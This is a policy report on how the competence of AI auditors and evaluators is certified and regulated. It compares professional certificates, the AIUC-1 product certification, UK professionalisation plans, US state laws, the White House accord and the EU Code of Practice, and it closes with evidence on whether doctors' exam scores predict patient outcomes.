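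Passing the AAIA exam does not show that someone knows how to elicit a model's abilities. Testing methods are one of seven topics that Digicomp lists under AI operations. If ISACA spread the AI operations questions evenly, about six would be on testing methods. Some of those could be about dangerous capabilities, but together they would have to cover every kind of AI, from fraud detection to chatbots.

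PECB's certificate is for auditors of management systems, so it would be unfair to criticise it for leaving out work they don't do. But it can mislead when somebody uses it for another purpose. In the earlier example of a developer that tests its model with questions about biological weapons, a PECB lead auditor should know how to check that staff followed the procedure, but nothing in the syllabus prepares her to judge whether the test was a good one. If the developer's safety case then cites "a certified AI auditor", readers may well assume that she judged the test too.

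### Accreditation of the people who certify auditors

A buyer would at least know from ISO/IEC 17024 accreditation that somebody had checked how an issuer runs its exams. PECB states in its scheme that it follows the 2012 edition of that standard, and it lists accreditation from IAS, UKAS and the French body COFRAC.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) gives a different picture. It says that some certifications can demonstrate competence in AI assurance, the British term for measuring and reporting how trustworthy an AI system is, which includes auditing. But it adds that their quality is hard to establish and that none come from organisations accredited by UKAS. Taken literally, the two statements conflict. UKAS may have accredited PECB later, or the government may have meant accreditation for AI certificates in particular, since a body can be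 accredited for its information security certificates but not for newer ones. PECB's badge page does not specify whether its accreditation includes the ISO/IEC 42001 scheme. A buyer can settle the question by looking up each accreditation body's published schedule, which lists the schemes it has checked.

Even accreditation for this exact scheme would not change the syllabus. An accreditation body would check whether the exam matches PECB's own job analysis, which defines the job as auditing a management system.

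### Certificates for AI products

Some AI certificates apply to products rather than people, and people easily confuse the two kinds. The public also overestimates how much AI products are checked. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market.

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint offering. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). It combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, as stated in the title of *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). SOC 2 is an established type of report in which an accounting firm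 examines a company's controls. Those controls cover the security, availability and processing integrity of systems that handle users' data, and the confidentiality and privacy of that data, according to *A new frontier* (Journal of Accountancy). AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, which can take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a file.

To get an AIUC-1 certificate, a company first chooses which of its agents to submit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC's staff then compare the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and help it close the gaps. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. The certificate is based on quarterly red-teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls (Cloud Security Alliance).

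Testers therefore run experiments on the agent, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require. Quarterly tests also suit a fast-changing technology far better than a full audit every three years. But the testers attack the agent as sold, with its instructions and filters in place. If it withstands the attacks, that is much stronger evidence about the filters than about what the underlying model could do without them.

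Only licensed accounting firms can issue SOC 2 reports, and AIUC decides which firms may assess companies against AIUC-1. AIUC calls its approval accreditation, but no outside accreditation body backs it. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced on 4 November that it had moved to full accreditation for AIUC-1. It has also held ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 audits since May 2025 (Sensiba). The firm's record calls both approvals accreditation, although only ANAB is accountable to other accreditation bodies.

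The accountants don't have to be good at attacking AI agents, because they collect evidence and write the report while AIUC does the technical testing. A reader who wants to know how hard the testers tried therefore has to ask about AIUC's staff, because the accountants' CPA licences don't show this.

AIUC wrote the standard, approves the assessors, helps clients to meet the requirements, runs the tests and sells insurance for AI agents. A certification body for ISO/IEC 42001 would break the rules on impartiality by advising a client in this way. The insurance may give AIUC a reason to test strictly, because lenient testing will cost it money if it bears part of the loss when a certified agent fails. In that case, its insurance claims will also in time form the sort of track record that Goldman thought novices should look for. But claims take years to build up, and an insurer has little reason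 to care about harms that its policies exclude.

The client also chooses and pays the accounting firm, which already worries accountants in ordinary SOC work. CPAs warn that a push for fast, high-volume services may reduce quality and objectivity, the Journal of Accountancy reports.

### What people in the field think of certificates

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen work at two research and advocacy organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington. Between November 2024 and February 2025 they and their colleagues interviewed 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write technical standards or run training and certification. They wanted to know what it would take to turn AI assurance into a profession.

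The interviewees agreed that the work needs technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of risk management, and that hardly anyone is strong in all three. They preferred a team of specialists to several generalists. This limits what any certificate can show, because a team can consist entirely of certified people and still have nobody who understands the system it is auditing.

The interviewees disagreed on the details, including what an "audit" is, which activities belong to assurance, and how much of each skill a person needs. They also thought that frontier models might require different methods and specialists, for example to assess whether the models deceive people or can help with chemical and biological weapons. One said that the ways of evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is roughly right, someone who qualified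 on chatbots would have to learn mostly new methods to evaluate agents.

Nearly all the interviewees still wanted some form of certification or accreditation. Their doubts were about whether clients could use it. One interviewee, who had a stake in certification, said that some certificates only look nice while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell which is which.

People who already do the work well may also see no reason to apply. Groves and colleagues point out that a certificate could then become a sign of inexperience. It would also be weaker evidence of competence, because the same exam produces a less skilled group of holders if experts don't take it.

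The interviewees were especially critical of standards that require only that a process exists. One auditor said a company could comply with some ISO/IEC 42001 criteria by doing very little or an enormous amount, and that he or she "could build a Walmart between the two". An exam based on such a standard will be easy to mark because it has clear right answers, but the auditor's complaint is that those answers don't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one.

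When asked who should issue certificates, many interviewees suggested their own organisation. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial and that the interviewees had conflicting incentives. Fifteen interviews can show which arguments people in the field are making, but not how common each one is. The researchers collected opinions about certificates and did not compare the work of certified and uncertified auditors.

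The most relevant of their seven recommendations is to split certificates into tracks, which might cover technical testing, legal questions and risk management, with further modules for particular industries. Privacy professionals can already start with a general certificate and add one in healthcare. The researchers also suggest that universities teach modules on evaluating AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

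Separate tracks would make Walton's field question much easier to answer, since the certificate would name the field. They would also reduce the danger, described by Groves and colleagues, that someone with a general certificate assumes it qualifies them to assess AI in finance or medicine and approves a system that isn't safe there. But each track needs an exam, and the researchers say it is still unresolved how to turn today's methods for evaluating frontier models into standards and certificates.

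### Britain's plan for a profession

The British government has done more than most to plan such a profession. By its count, more than 524 companies in the country sold AI assurance in 2024, and the sector employed about 12,500 people. Assurance firms told the government they struggled to find staff with the right skills.

In its roadmap of September 2025, the UK government compared three ways to improve quality:

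| Approach | What somebody would check | The government's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Whether an individual has the skills and qualifications | The profession's scope and skills are not yet defined |
| Certification of processes | Whether a firm's method, such as its bias audit, meets a standard | Good practice is still emerging, and certification could imply a consensus that doesn't exist |
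| Accreditation of firms | Whether a firm is competent and impartial | There are few standards to accredit firms against |

It chose professionalisation, and proposed to start with auditors because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance. But it thought a regulator and a professional standard might be premature. It would first support a code of ethics and a description of the skills people need, then consider a certificate or register.

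The government's choice is a little surprising. It rejected process certification for now because nobody agrees on the right processes, but it is also hard to examine people on auditing without some agreement about how to audit. The plan avoids this problem only because it postpones the exam.

Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, suggested to the government that all auditors need to understand risks, regulation and the sector they work in. Those who review governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Occupational standards already describe many of these skills individually, but not the combination. Firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. The government thought IAPP's certificate and courses in cybersecurity, data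 science or internal audit might each supply part of what is missing.

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to carry out the plan. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, leads it. The founding members also include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute, along with two independent experts. In its first year the consortium is to produce:

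- a framework of skills and competencies for people who work in AI assurance
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration
- a statement of what information assessors need from the companies they assess
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries
- recommendations on how to expand the profession and gain formal recognition for it

If the year runs from the launch, all of this is due by mid-2027. The skills framework matters most for competence, because any later exam would probably be based on it. It could require assessors of frontier models to know about elicitation and safeguard testing, or describe an all-purpose assessor in terms as general as those of the existing syllabuses.

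The founding members know a great deal about standards, measurement and professional bodies, but they do not include a frontier developer or the government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models. Observers and an industry advisory group may supply some of the knowledge those organisations would have brought. Some members also have an interest in the result. BCS had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before it took charge, BSI sells auditor qualifications, and the Chartered Quality Institute runs a register of auditors. Such interests are hard to avoid, because the organisations that know how to build a profession are usually the ones that would earn money from it, but they are a reason to publish the evidence behind the framework.

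The register could also mislead people. BCS thinks practitioners would probably show that they follow the code of ethics through a professional register. Such a register would record a promise about conduct, but clients who see a government-backed list of AI assurance professionals may assume that the ability of everyone on it has been tested.

### Certify now or wait?

The argument for introducing certificates soon is that companies already pay for AI audits but have little evidence about which providers are good. A certificate could exclude some who lack basic knowledge, give newcomers a route into the work and help small firms compete with famous ones. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that annual audits should become compulsory in 2027, because a fixed date would give the industry time to prepare and give developers a reason to organize their records. Some others would accept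 imperfect standards to get started.

Those who would rather wait think that early certificates could make poor methods permanent. They point to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of software used in hiring. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the share of that group the software selects divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest rate. A program that ignored the applications and picked one person in ten at random would be useless, but it would select about 10% of every group, so its impact ratios would all be close to 1, the best possible result. Because the law doesn't require auditors to measure accuracy, an exam written around it would produce auditors who calculate the ratio correctly and have no reason to notice that such a program is useless.

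Defenders of the law reply that it made audits normal and that lawmakers can improve the metric later. The second point depends on how quickly people revise a rule once they have built courses, exams and careers on it. PECB did not change the subjects of its lead auditor exam between December 2024 and July 2026, which isn't encouraging. Frontier models can also change substantially in the time it takes to build an exam properly.

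But if professional bodies wait until the methods are settled, clients will go on using the certificates already on sale, including for work that the issuers never examined.

The arguments for waiting also apply to some parts of the job much more than others. An auditor's duties to read the evidence, disclose who pays her and refuse work she doesn't understand don't depend on a new science of evaluation. The loss of Nimrod XV230 showed how much damage an adviser can do by neglecting a duty as simple as reading the evidence. Data protection law, sampling and the rules of ISO/IEC 42001 are also settled enough to test. Elicitation is still too unsettled, so an exam on it in 2026 would mostly reflect what its authors believed that year.

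A certificate could therefore cover the settled subjects now, provided its scope excludes the rest in words a client will understand. One interviewee said the difficulty was finding something general enough to survive changes in the field and precise enough to mean anything. The existing certificates are general enough, and their issuers could easily make them more precise by printing on each one the date of the syllabus and the kinds of AI system and assessment the exam did not cover.

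## What do laws on frontier AI audits require of the auditor?

In the second half of 2026, Illinois and California passed laws about AI auditors, and six AI companies promised the White House that they would hire AI auditors. The EU had already published rules for outside testers of the most capable models. None of these texts requires an auditor to hold one of the certificates now on sale. They describe the necessary competence in general terms, so the auditor, the company under audit or a public authority, depending on the text, has to decide whether a particular auditor has it.

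The knowledge an auditor needs also depends on the question she has to answer. A compliance audit establishes whether a developer followed the law and its own published rules, while a risk judgement establishes whether a model is acceptably safe.

The developer in the earlier example released a model that correctly answered 35% of the questions about biological weapons, because its rule required special approval only above 60%. A compliance auditor would check whether staff followed that rule, and the company could pass just as easily with a limit of 95%. A risk assessor would have to decide whether a model that scores 35% is safe to release, which takes knowledge of biology and of how to elicit a model's best performance. A safety case needs the risk assessor's judgment, but a company can truthfully write "independently audited" after either kind of review.

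### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party to audit them every year. Such developers are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts for each company on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of these companies.

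The third party must "possess demonstrated competence to perform the audit". Under the enacted text, the auditor must have experience of hiring technical experts on frontier model safety, whether as staff or as contractors. A firm can therefore meet this clause by having hired such experts at some point, even if none of them works on the audit in question. Skadden instead describes the competence requirement as including the expertise itself.

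Suppose three firms bid for an audit in 2028. An accounting firm hired two AI safety researchers for another client last year, but plans to send a team of accountants. It has the experience the clause mentions, so anyone objecting to its bid would have to rely on the broader requirement of competence "to perform the audit". A research group of ten people has tested frontier models for five years, but has never checked whether a company complied with anything. Two of the best researchers in the field founded the third firm a month ago. They have the expertise themselves, but on a literal reading their firm has almost no experience of employing people with that expertise. A court would probably read the clause more generously, but the wording suits the accounting firm best.

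Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". "Generally accepted auditing standards" is an accounting term for the rules for auditing financial statements. The Act doesn't define it, and there is no comparable set of agreed rules for auditing frontier developers.

No public body approves the auditor. The developer chooses and pays the firm, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general receive a redacted copy of the audit report, which must list the people involved, so officials can look into their backgrounds afterwards. An attorney general who thought an auditor was incompetent could sue the developer and argue that it had not had an audit "as required". A judge would then decide what "demonstrated competence" means. The Act sets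 no penalty for the auditor. The developer's penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the audit rule, and at most $3 million for a later one.

The audit assesses compliance. A developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. The framework must describe how the developer decides which capabilities are dangerous and how it reviews its safeguards before release. The Act sets no limits of its own, so the developer in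 the example could keep its 60% rule. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.

The auditor still has to consider some questions of risk. The audited section of the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, the auditor has to consider whether the claim breaks this rule. The Act allows a statement made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances, so she doesn't have to establish whether the claim is true. But she can hardly judge whether it was reasonable without some idea of what a good test of the model looks like.

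The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The developer must keep any promise it makes there, such as having outside evaluators test every model, and the auditor will check that it does. A developer that promises less therefore has less to comply with under this provision. California's and New York's laws on frontier models contain a similar one, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

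The rules on access and reporting are stronger than those on competence. The developer must give the auditor all materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it may ban copying or require her to read them on its premises. Her report must describe her methods, the nature of the information she reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. An adviser who had read none of the documents, as in the Nimrod case, would have to disclose that or lie. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Outsiders can therefore ask Walton's question about backup evidence more easily about an Illinois audit than about most others.

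Illinois has left time for people to learn how to do the audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a policy newsletter, put the preparation time at roughly a year and a half from the bill's passage, and about 13 months of it remained in early December 2026. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so the first auditors may have only a short record to examine. The Act sets no deadline for their reports.

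### California's register of auditors

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. Under its final text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 doesn't require any company to buy such an audit.

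An auditor registers with the Government Operations Agency, the department that looks after the state's administration and technology. There is no examination and no minimum experience. The auditor, which can be a person or a firm, has to supply:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of itself and its services in up to 500 words
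- its standard operating procedure, with the standards it applies

The procedure must also explain the basis for any claims the auditor makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. For example, an auditor that advertises that its method finds 90% of faults would have to describe its evidence. This part of the register is the most likely to help a buyer judge quality. However, auditors can redact trade secrets from the explanation, and those that make no such claims don't have to give one.

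The firm must make sure that the people it assigns "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" for the audit, including any specialised expertise the subject demands. This is better than the Illinois wording in one respect, because it covers the team doing the work rather than people the firm once hired. It also matches the advice of interviewees who told Groves and colleagues that they preferred teams of specialists to generalists.

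The firm decides for itself whether its team is good enough. If it knows little about frontier models, it may not realise what its team is missing. The person who selects an audit team under ISO/IEC 42006 may have the same problem. An outsider usually gets involved only after a complaint. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and a firm is not allowed to punish an employee who does so. The agency may then investigate, and can remove the firm from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. An employee who sees that nobody on her team understands the tests is probably best placed to complain.

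The law allows the Government Operations Agency to adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, but doesn't require it to. The agency could, for example, require firms that audit frontier developers to have somebody with experience of testing models.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its standards of independence, objectivity and integrity, which include the rule on team competence, if they follow their own professional standards. Those standards come from California's accountancy law and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Under the AICPA's code of conduct, accountants should accept only work they can reasonably expect to complete competently, so a firm with no AI specialists should hire some or decline the audit.

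The exemption is therefore narrower than it may look, but it has two consequences. If the agency adopts stricter competence standards for AI auditors, accountants can apparently meet them by following their own profession's standards. And if the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it passes the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which is used to deciding whether an accountant was careful and independent but would have less experience deciding whether she should have noticed that a safety test was too easy.

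An audit under AB 1405 is a compliance audit by definition. Someone who only runs experiments to see whether a model can help with cyberattacks probably doesn't need to register, because she isn't assessing the controls a company needs to comply with the law. The auditor's report must include the scope, the results and whether the company followed its own safety rules. It must also disclose anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access she was given. Readers of a safety case need to know about these omissions and gaps, but the auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

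The agency must display a notice that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state. The state will have checked very little before registration.

### California's designated verifiers

California's other law, SB 813, comes closer to an official check of expertise. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets the same agency, the Government Operations Agency, designate AI auditors as "independent verification organizations". Before an auditor can use that title, the agency must decide that the auditor has "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model" and in identifying the measurements and methods behind such an assessment.

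By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the criteria and the requirements for applications. Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency verify this information. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff or contractors with "sufficient technical expertise", manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or ending a designation, including for conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's competence. The law gives no date for the first designation.

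The agency will decide what "sufficient" means, and it isn't an expert on frontier models either. It has to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is a sensible way to find out what a good assessor knows, but it lets employees of the companies under assessment help define a good assessor. Engineers from rival companies may at least disagree with one another. Goldman's point about meta-experts applies here, since a designation will be about as reliable as the people who helped write the criteria.

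Developers don't have to use a designated organisation. The main incentive to use one is that, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit of the system that followed a standard identified under SB 813. The audit doesn't settle the case.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, originally proposed much more. An early version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models as safe, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Developers would have bought a risk judgement with great legal weight from certifiers whose competence nobody yet knew how to test. A California Assembly analysis describes a later version that separated minimum compliance from "advanced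 safety standards", which would have shown whether a system substantially exceeded the minimum and achieved demonstrable results.

The final text leaves out the certificates and the two levels of standard, and the remaining definitions fit together a little awkwardly. It defines a verification organisation as a kind of auditor and audits as checks on compliance, but an organisation qualifies through its expertise in assessing risk. The law also specifies that these organisations don't have to audit compliance with state law. A designated body could therefore sell a compliance audit, a risk assessment or both, so a reader who sees "verification organisation" on a report still has to check which one it contains.

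Licensing would go further than either Californian law because the state would check auditors' qualifications before letting them practise. Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study of licensing, but a study doesn't require developers to have audits or auditors to qualify.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

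- controls on the model's capabilities and alignment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and unintended hacking by the model itself
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them

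The external assessor has a more technical job here than in Illinois. Finding out whether a filter works requires trying to get around it, whereas a compliance auditor might only confirm that the company installed and tested it. But the assessor would still not be judging whether the model is acceptably safe, because a filter can work as designed and cover too few dangers.

The accord is voluntary. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

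In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), the chief executive of Schellman, writes that the short accord doesn't define who qualifies to conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on quality.

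Her company sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but her description of the gap is fair. She also acknowledges that neither technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, nor assurance professionals like her, who understand controls and evidence, are automatically qualified by their background to assess every part of an AI system. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 audits, which Schellman holds, wouldn't close the gap by itself, because it doesn't show that a firm can test whether a safeguard works.

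According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since set themselves a deadline of 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, and January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. If they keep to this timetable, they will choose their auditors before settling the standards the auditors are supposed to apply. They will also choose them a year before Illinois requires any competence and before California publishes its criteria, so each company can decide for itself what a qualified auditor is.

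### The EU's evaluators and scientific panel

The EU's rules are the most specific about expertise and concern risk more directly. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies directly.

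Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. An evaluator is "adequately qualified" if she has significant expertise in the particular risk, along with skill and experience in evaluating models, has proper information security, and agrees to protect any confidential information she needs to see.

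The condition on expertise addresses Walton's field question better than the American texts do. A specialist in cyberattacks who has tested many models wouldn't qualify to test whether they could help with biological weapons. The Code's examples of suitable backgrounds for evaluation teams include a doctorate or equivalent research experience relevant to the risk, having developed a widely used evaluation method, and three years' work in a directly relevant field. If the field is too new for that, equivalent experience in a neighbouring one is enough. This exception is likely to matter because few people could have three years' experience of testing AI agents by late 2026.

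These backgrounds are all indirect evidence of competence. Somebody can have a doctorate in virology and be bad at eliciting information about viruses from a model. Developing a widely used test is better evidence, because other researchers have had a chance to find its faults.

The company chooses the evaluator, but it must explain the choice to the AI Office in the report it submits on each model. The AI Office can therefore question an evaluator's qualifications, though it doesn't approve evaluators in advance.

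A company can do without an external evaluator if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, another model that has already been through the process, or if it can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This exception is an open admission that qualified people are scarce. A company could abuse it by offering low fees or unattractive conditions and then reporting that nobody suitable applied. Illinois has no such exception, so a developer there must hire an auditor in 2028 even if none of the available firms is suitable. It is hard to know which approach is worse. The European rule can leave a model without an outside test, but readers of the company's report will know that there wasn't one. In Illinois,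 readers might mistake an unsuitable firm's audit for a good one.

An external evaluator under the Code provides evidence about risk, but the company decides whether that risk is acceptable. In safety case terms, the evaluator supplies test results and the developer writes the conclusion.

A scientific panel can help public authorities form their own view. The AI Act requires the Commission to select the panel's members for their up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI. Members must also have particular competence in the field, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission must ensure fair representation of men and women and of different countries. It has capped the panel at 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms.

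The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The office can then evaluate the model, and can appoint panel members or other independent experts who meet the same criteria to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model for the evaluation, including its source code. These experts differ from all the auditors above because a public authority selects them as individuals and no developer pays them. However, the strict independence rule may exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models, because they work for the companies that build them. Froome noticed the same difficulty in defence projects.

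### Objections from industry

The California Chamber of Commerce and BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected mainly that there are no agreed standards for AI audits and that requirements will differ from one jurisdiction to the next.

The Chamber's representative told an Assembly committee that AB 1405 was "premature" because the field lacks objective standards and professional frameworks for evaluating auditors. She warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent or questionable audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal, a site that reports on public meetings. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, called it "a good first step". He testified that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements" and that registered auditors could create the same confidence in AI.

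The comparison with accounting supports the Chamber's case as much as his. People trust audited accounts partly because accountants agree on how a company should record its sales and debts, but there is no similar agreement on how to show that a model is safe to release. AB 1405 allows for this gap by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

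California still had reason not to wait, because companies already sell AI audits, and a register will show which methods they use and give employees and clients somewhere to complain. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, accepted changes in committee, and the final law opens the register in 2029 rather than 2027, the date in an earlier version. The delay lets the agency learn from SB 813's working groups. The Chamber's warning about distrust would be most justified if the agency never used its power to set standards of competence, because clients might then mistake a registration number for proof of skill despite the notice.

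A developer with customers in Chicago and Paris illustrates the objection about different jurisdictions. Its Illinois audit may soon require a firm that has employed safety experts, and the EU may soon require evaluators with expertise in each risk. If the developer signed the White House accord, it also needs an auditor under that agreement. One well-staffed firm could perhaps do all three jobs, but it would have to meet separate independence rules and write separate reports.

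SB 813 requires California's agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept reports that a company has already obtained for substantially similar requirements. Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's requirements, if the federal document requires equivalent audits and incident reports. Neither state automatically accepts an auditor that the other has accepted.

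Congress may eventually decide what is required of auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on audits by independent verification organisations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title. Common rules would make audits cheaper and easier to compare. But if Congress adopted a vague definition of competence, it would apply nationwide, and no state would have a stricter definition to learn from.

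Differences between jurisdictions are also useful while nobody knows which approach works. By 2030 it may be possible to compare audits by firms that developers chose freely with assessments by organisations that California designated. Somebody would have to collect the reports and check them against later incidents, but none of these laws assigns anyone that task.

More requirements will probably follow. A policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" and that California's two laws are only a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit rules.

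### The requirements side by side

| Instrument | Who must be audited | Question for the auditor | Competence required | Who checks it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Did the developer comply with the Act and its own framework? | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting frontier safety experts | The developer; possibly a court later | 1 January 2028 |
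| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Does the client have the controls that state law requires? | A team that collectively has the necessary skills; accountants can follow their own professional standards | The auditing firm; the state agency or accountancy board after a complaint | 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Compliance, risk or both | Demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks | The state agency, before designation | Criteria by 1 January 2028 |
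| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | None; it provides for a study of licensing | None | Nobody | No audit requirement |
| White House accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | Do the developer's controls work? | Not defined | The developer | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with two exceptions | What do tests show about each risk? | Expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models | The developer, which explains its choice to the AI Office | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
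| EU scientific panel | Any provider the AI Office decides to investigate | Does the model pose a systemic risk or break the rules? | Up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI | The European Commission, before appointment | Enforcement since August 2026 |

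## Do credentials predict good judgement?

The laws and certificates for AI auditors are based on the assumption that people with the right training, experience or licence judge better than people without them. Researchers can test this only where it eventually becomes clear who judged well. That seldom happens in safety assessment, so the best evidence comes from medicine, accounting, factory inspection and pollution control.

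### Doctors' exam scores and their patients

The strongest evidence that credentials predict good judgement comes from American hospitals. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray et al., 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating people in hospital. It compares each doctor's score in the American Board of Internal Medicine's certification exam with the outcomes of Medicare patients, most of them elderly, in 455,120 hospital stays.

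Patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter. They were also about 9% less likely to be readmitted within that time. About 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, so the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 patients.

The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for patients' characteristics and doctors' experience, so high scorers didn't do better merely because good hospitals hire them. High scorers may have been more conscientious as well as better informed, but that hardly matters for predicting which doctor will do better. Several of the researchers work for the ABIM, which sets the exam and has an interest in showing that it is useful.

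Gray and colleagues also tested the ratings that supervisors gave these doctors at the end of their training. The ratings predicted neither deaths nor readmissions, although the supervisors had watched the doctors at work. This weakens a common objection to exams, that they measure only how good people are at exams. The review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* describes a study of family doctors in which scores in the American licensing exam predicted later exam results but not supervisors' ratings. If such ratings don't predict how patients fare, failing to predict them is only weak evidence against the exam.

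The result is also a warning for safety engineering, which relies heavily on interviews, portfolios and observation. A supervisor's ratings provide little information if she rates nearly everyone as satisfactory, no matter how long she has watched them.

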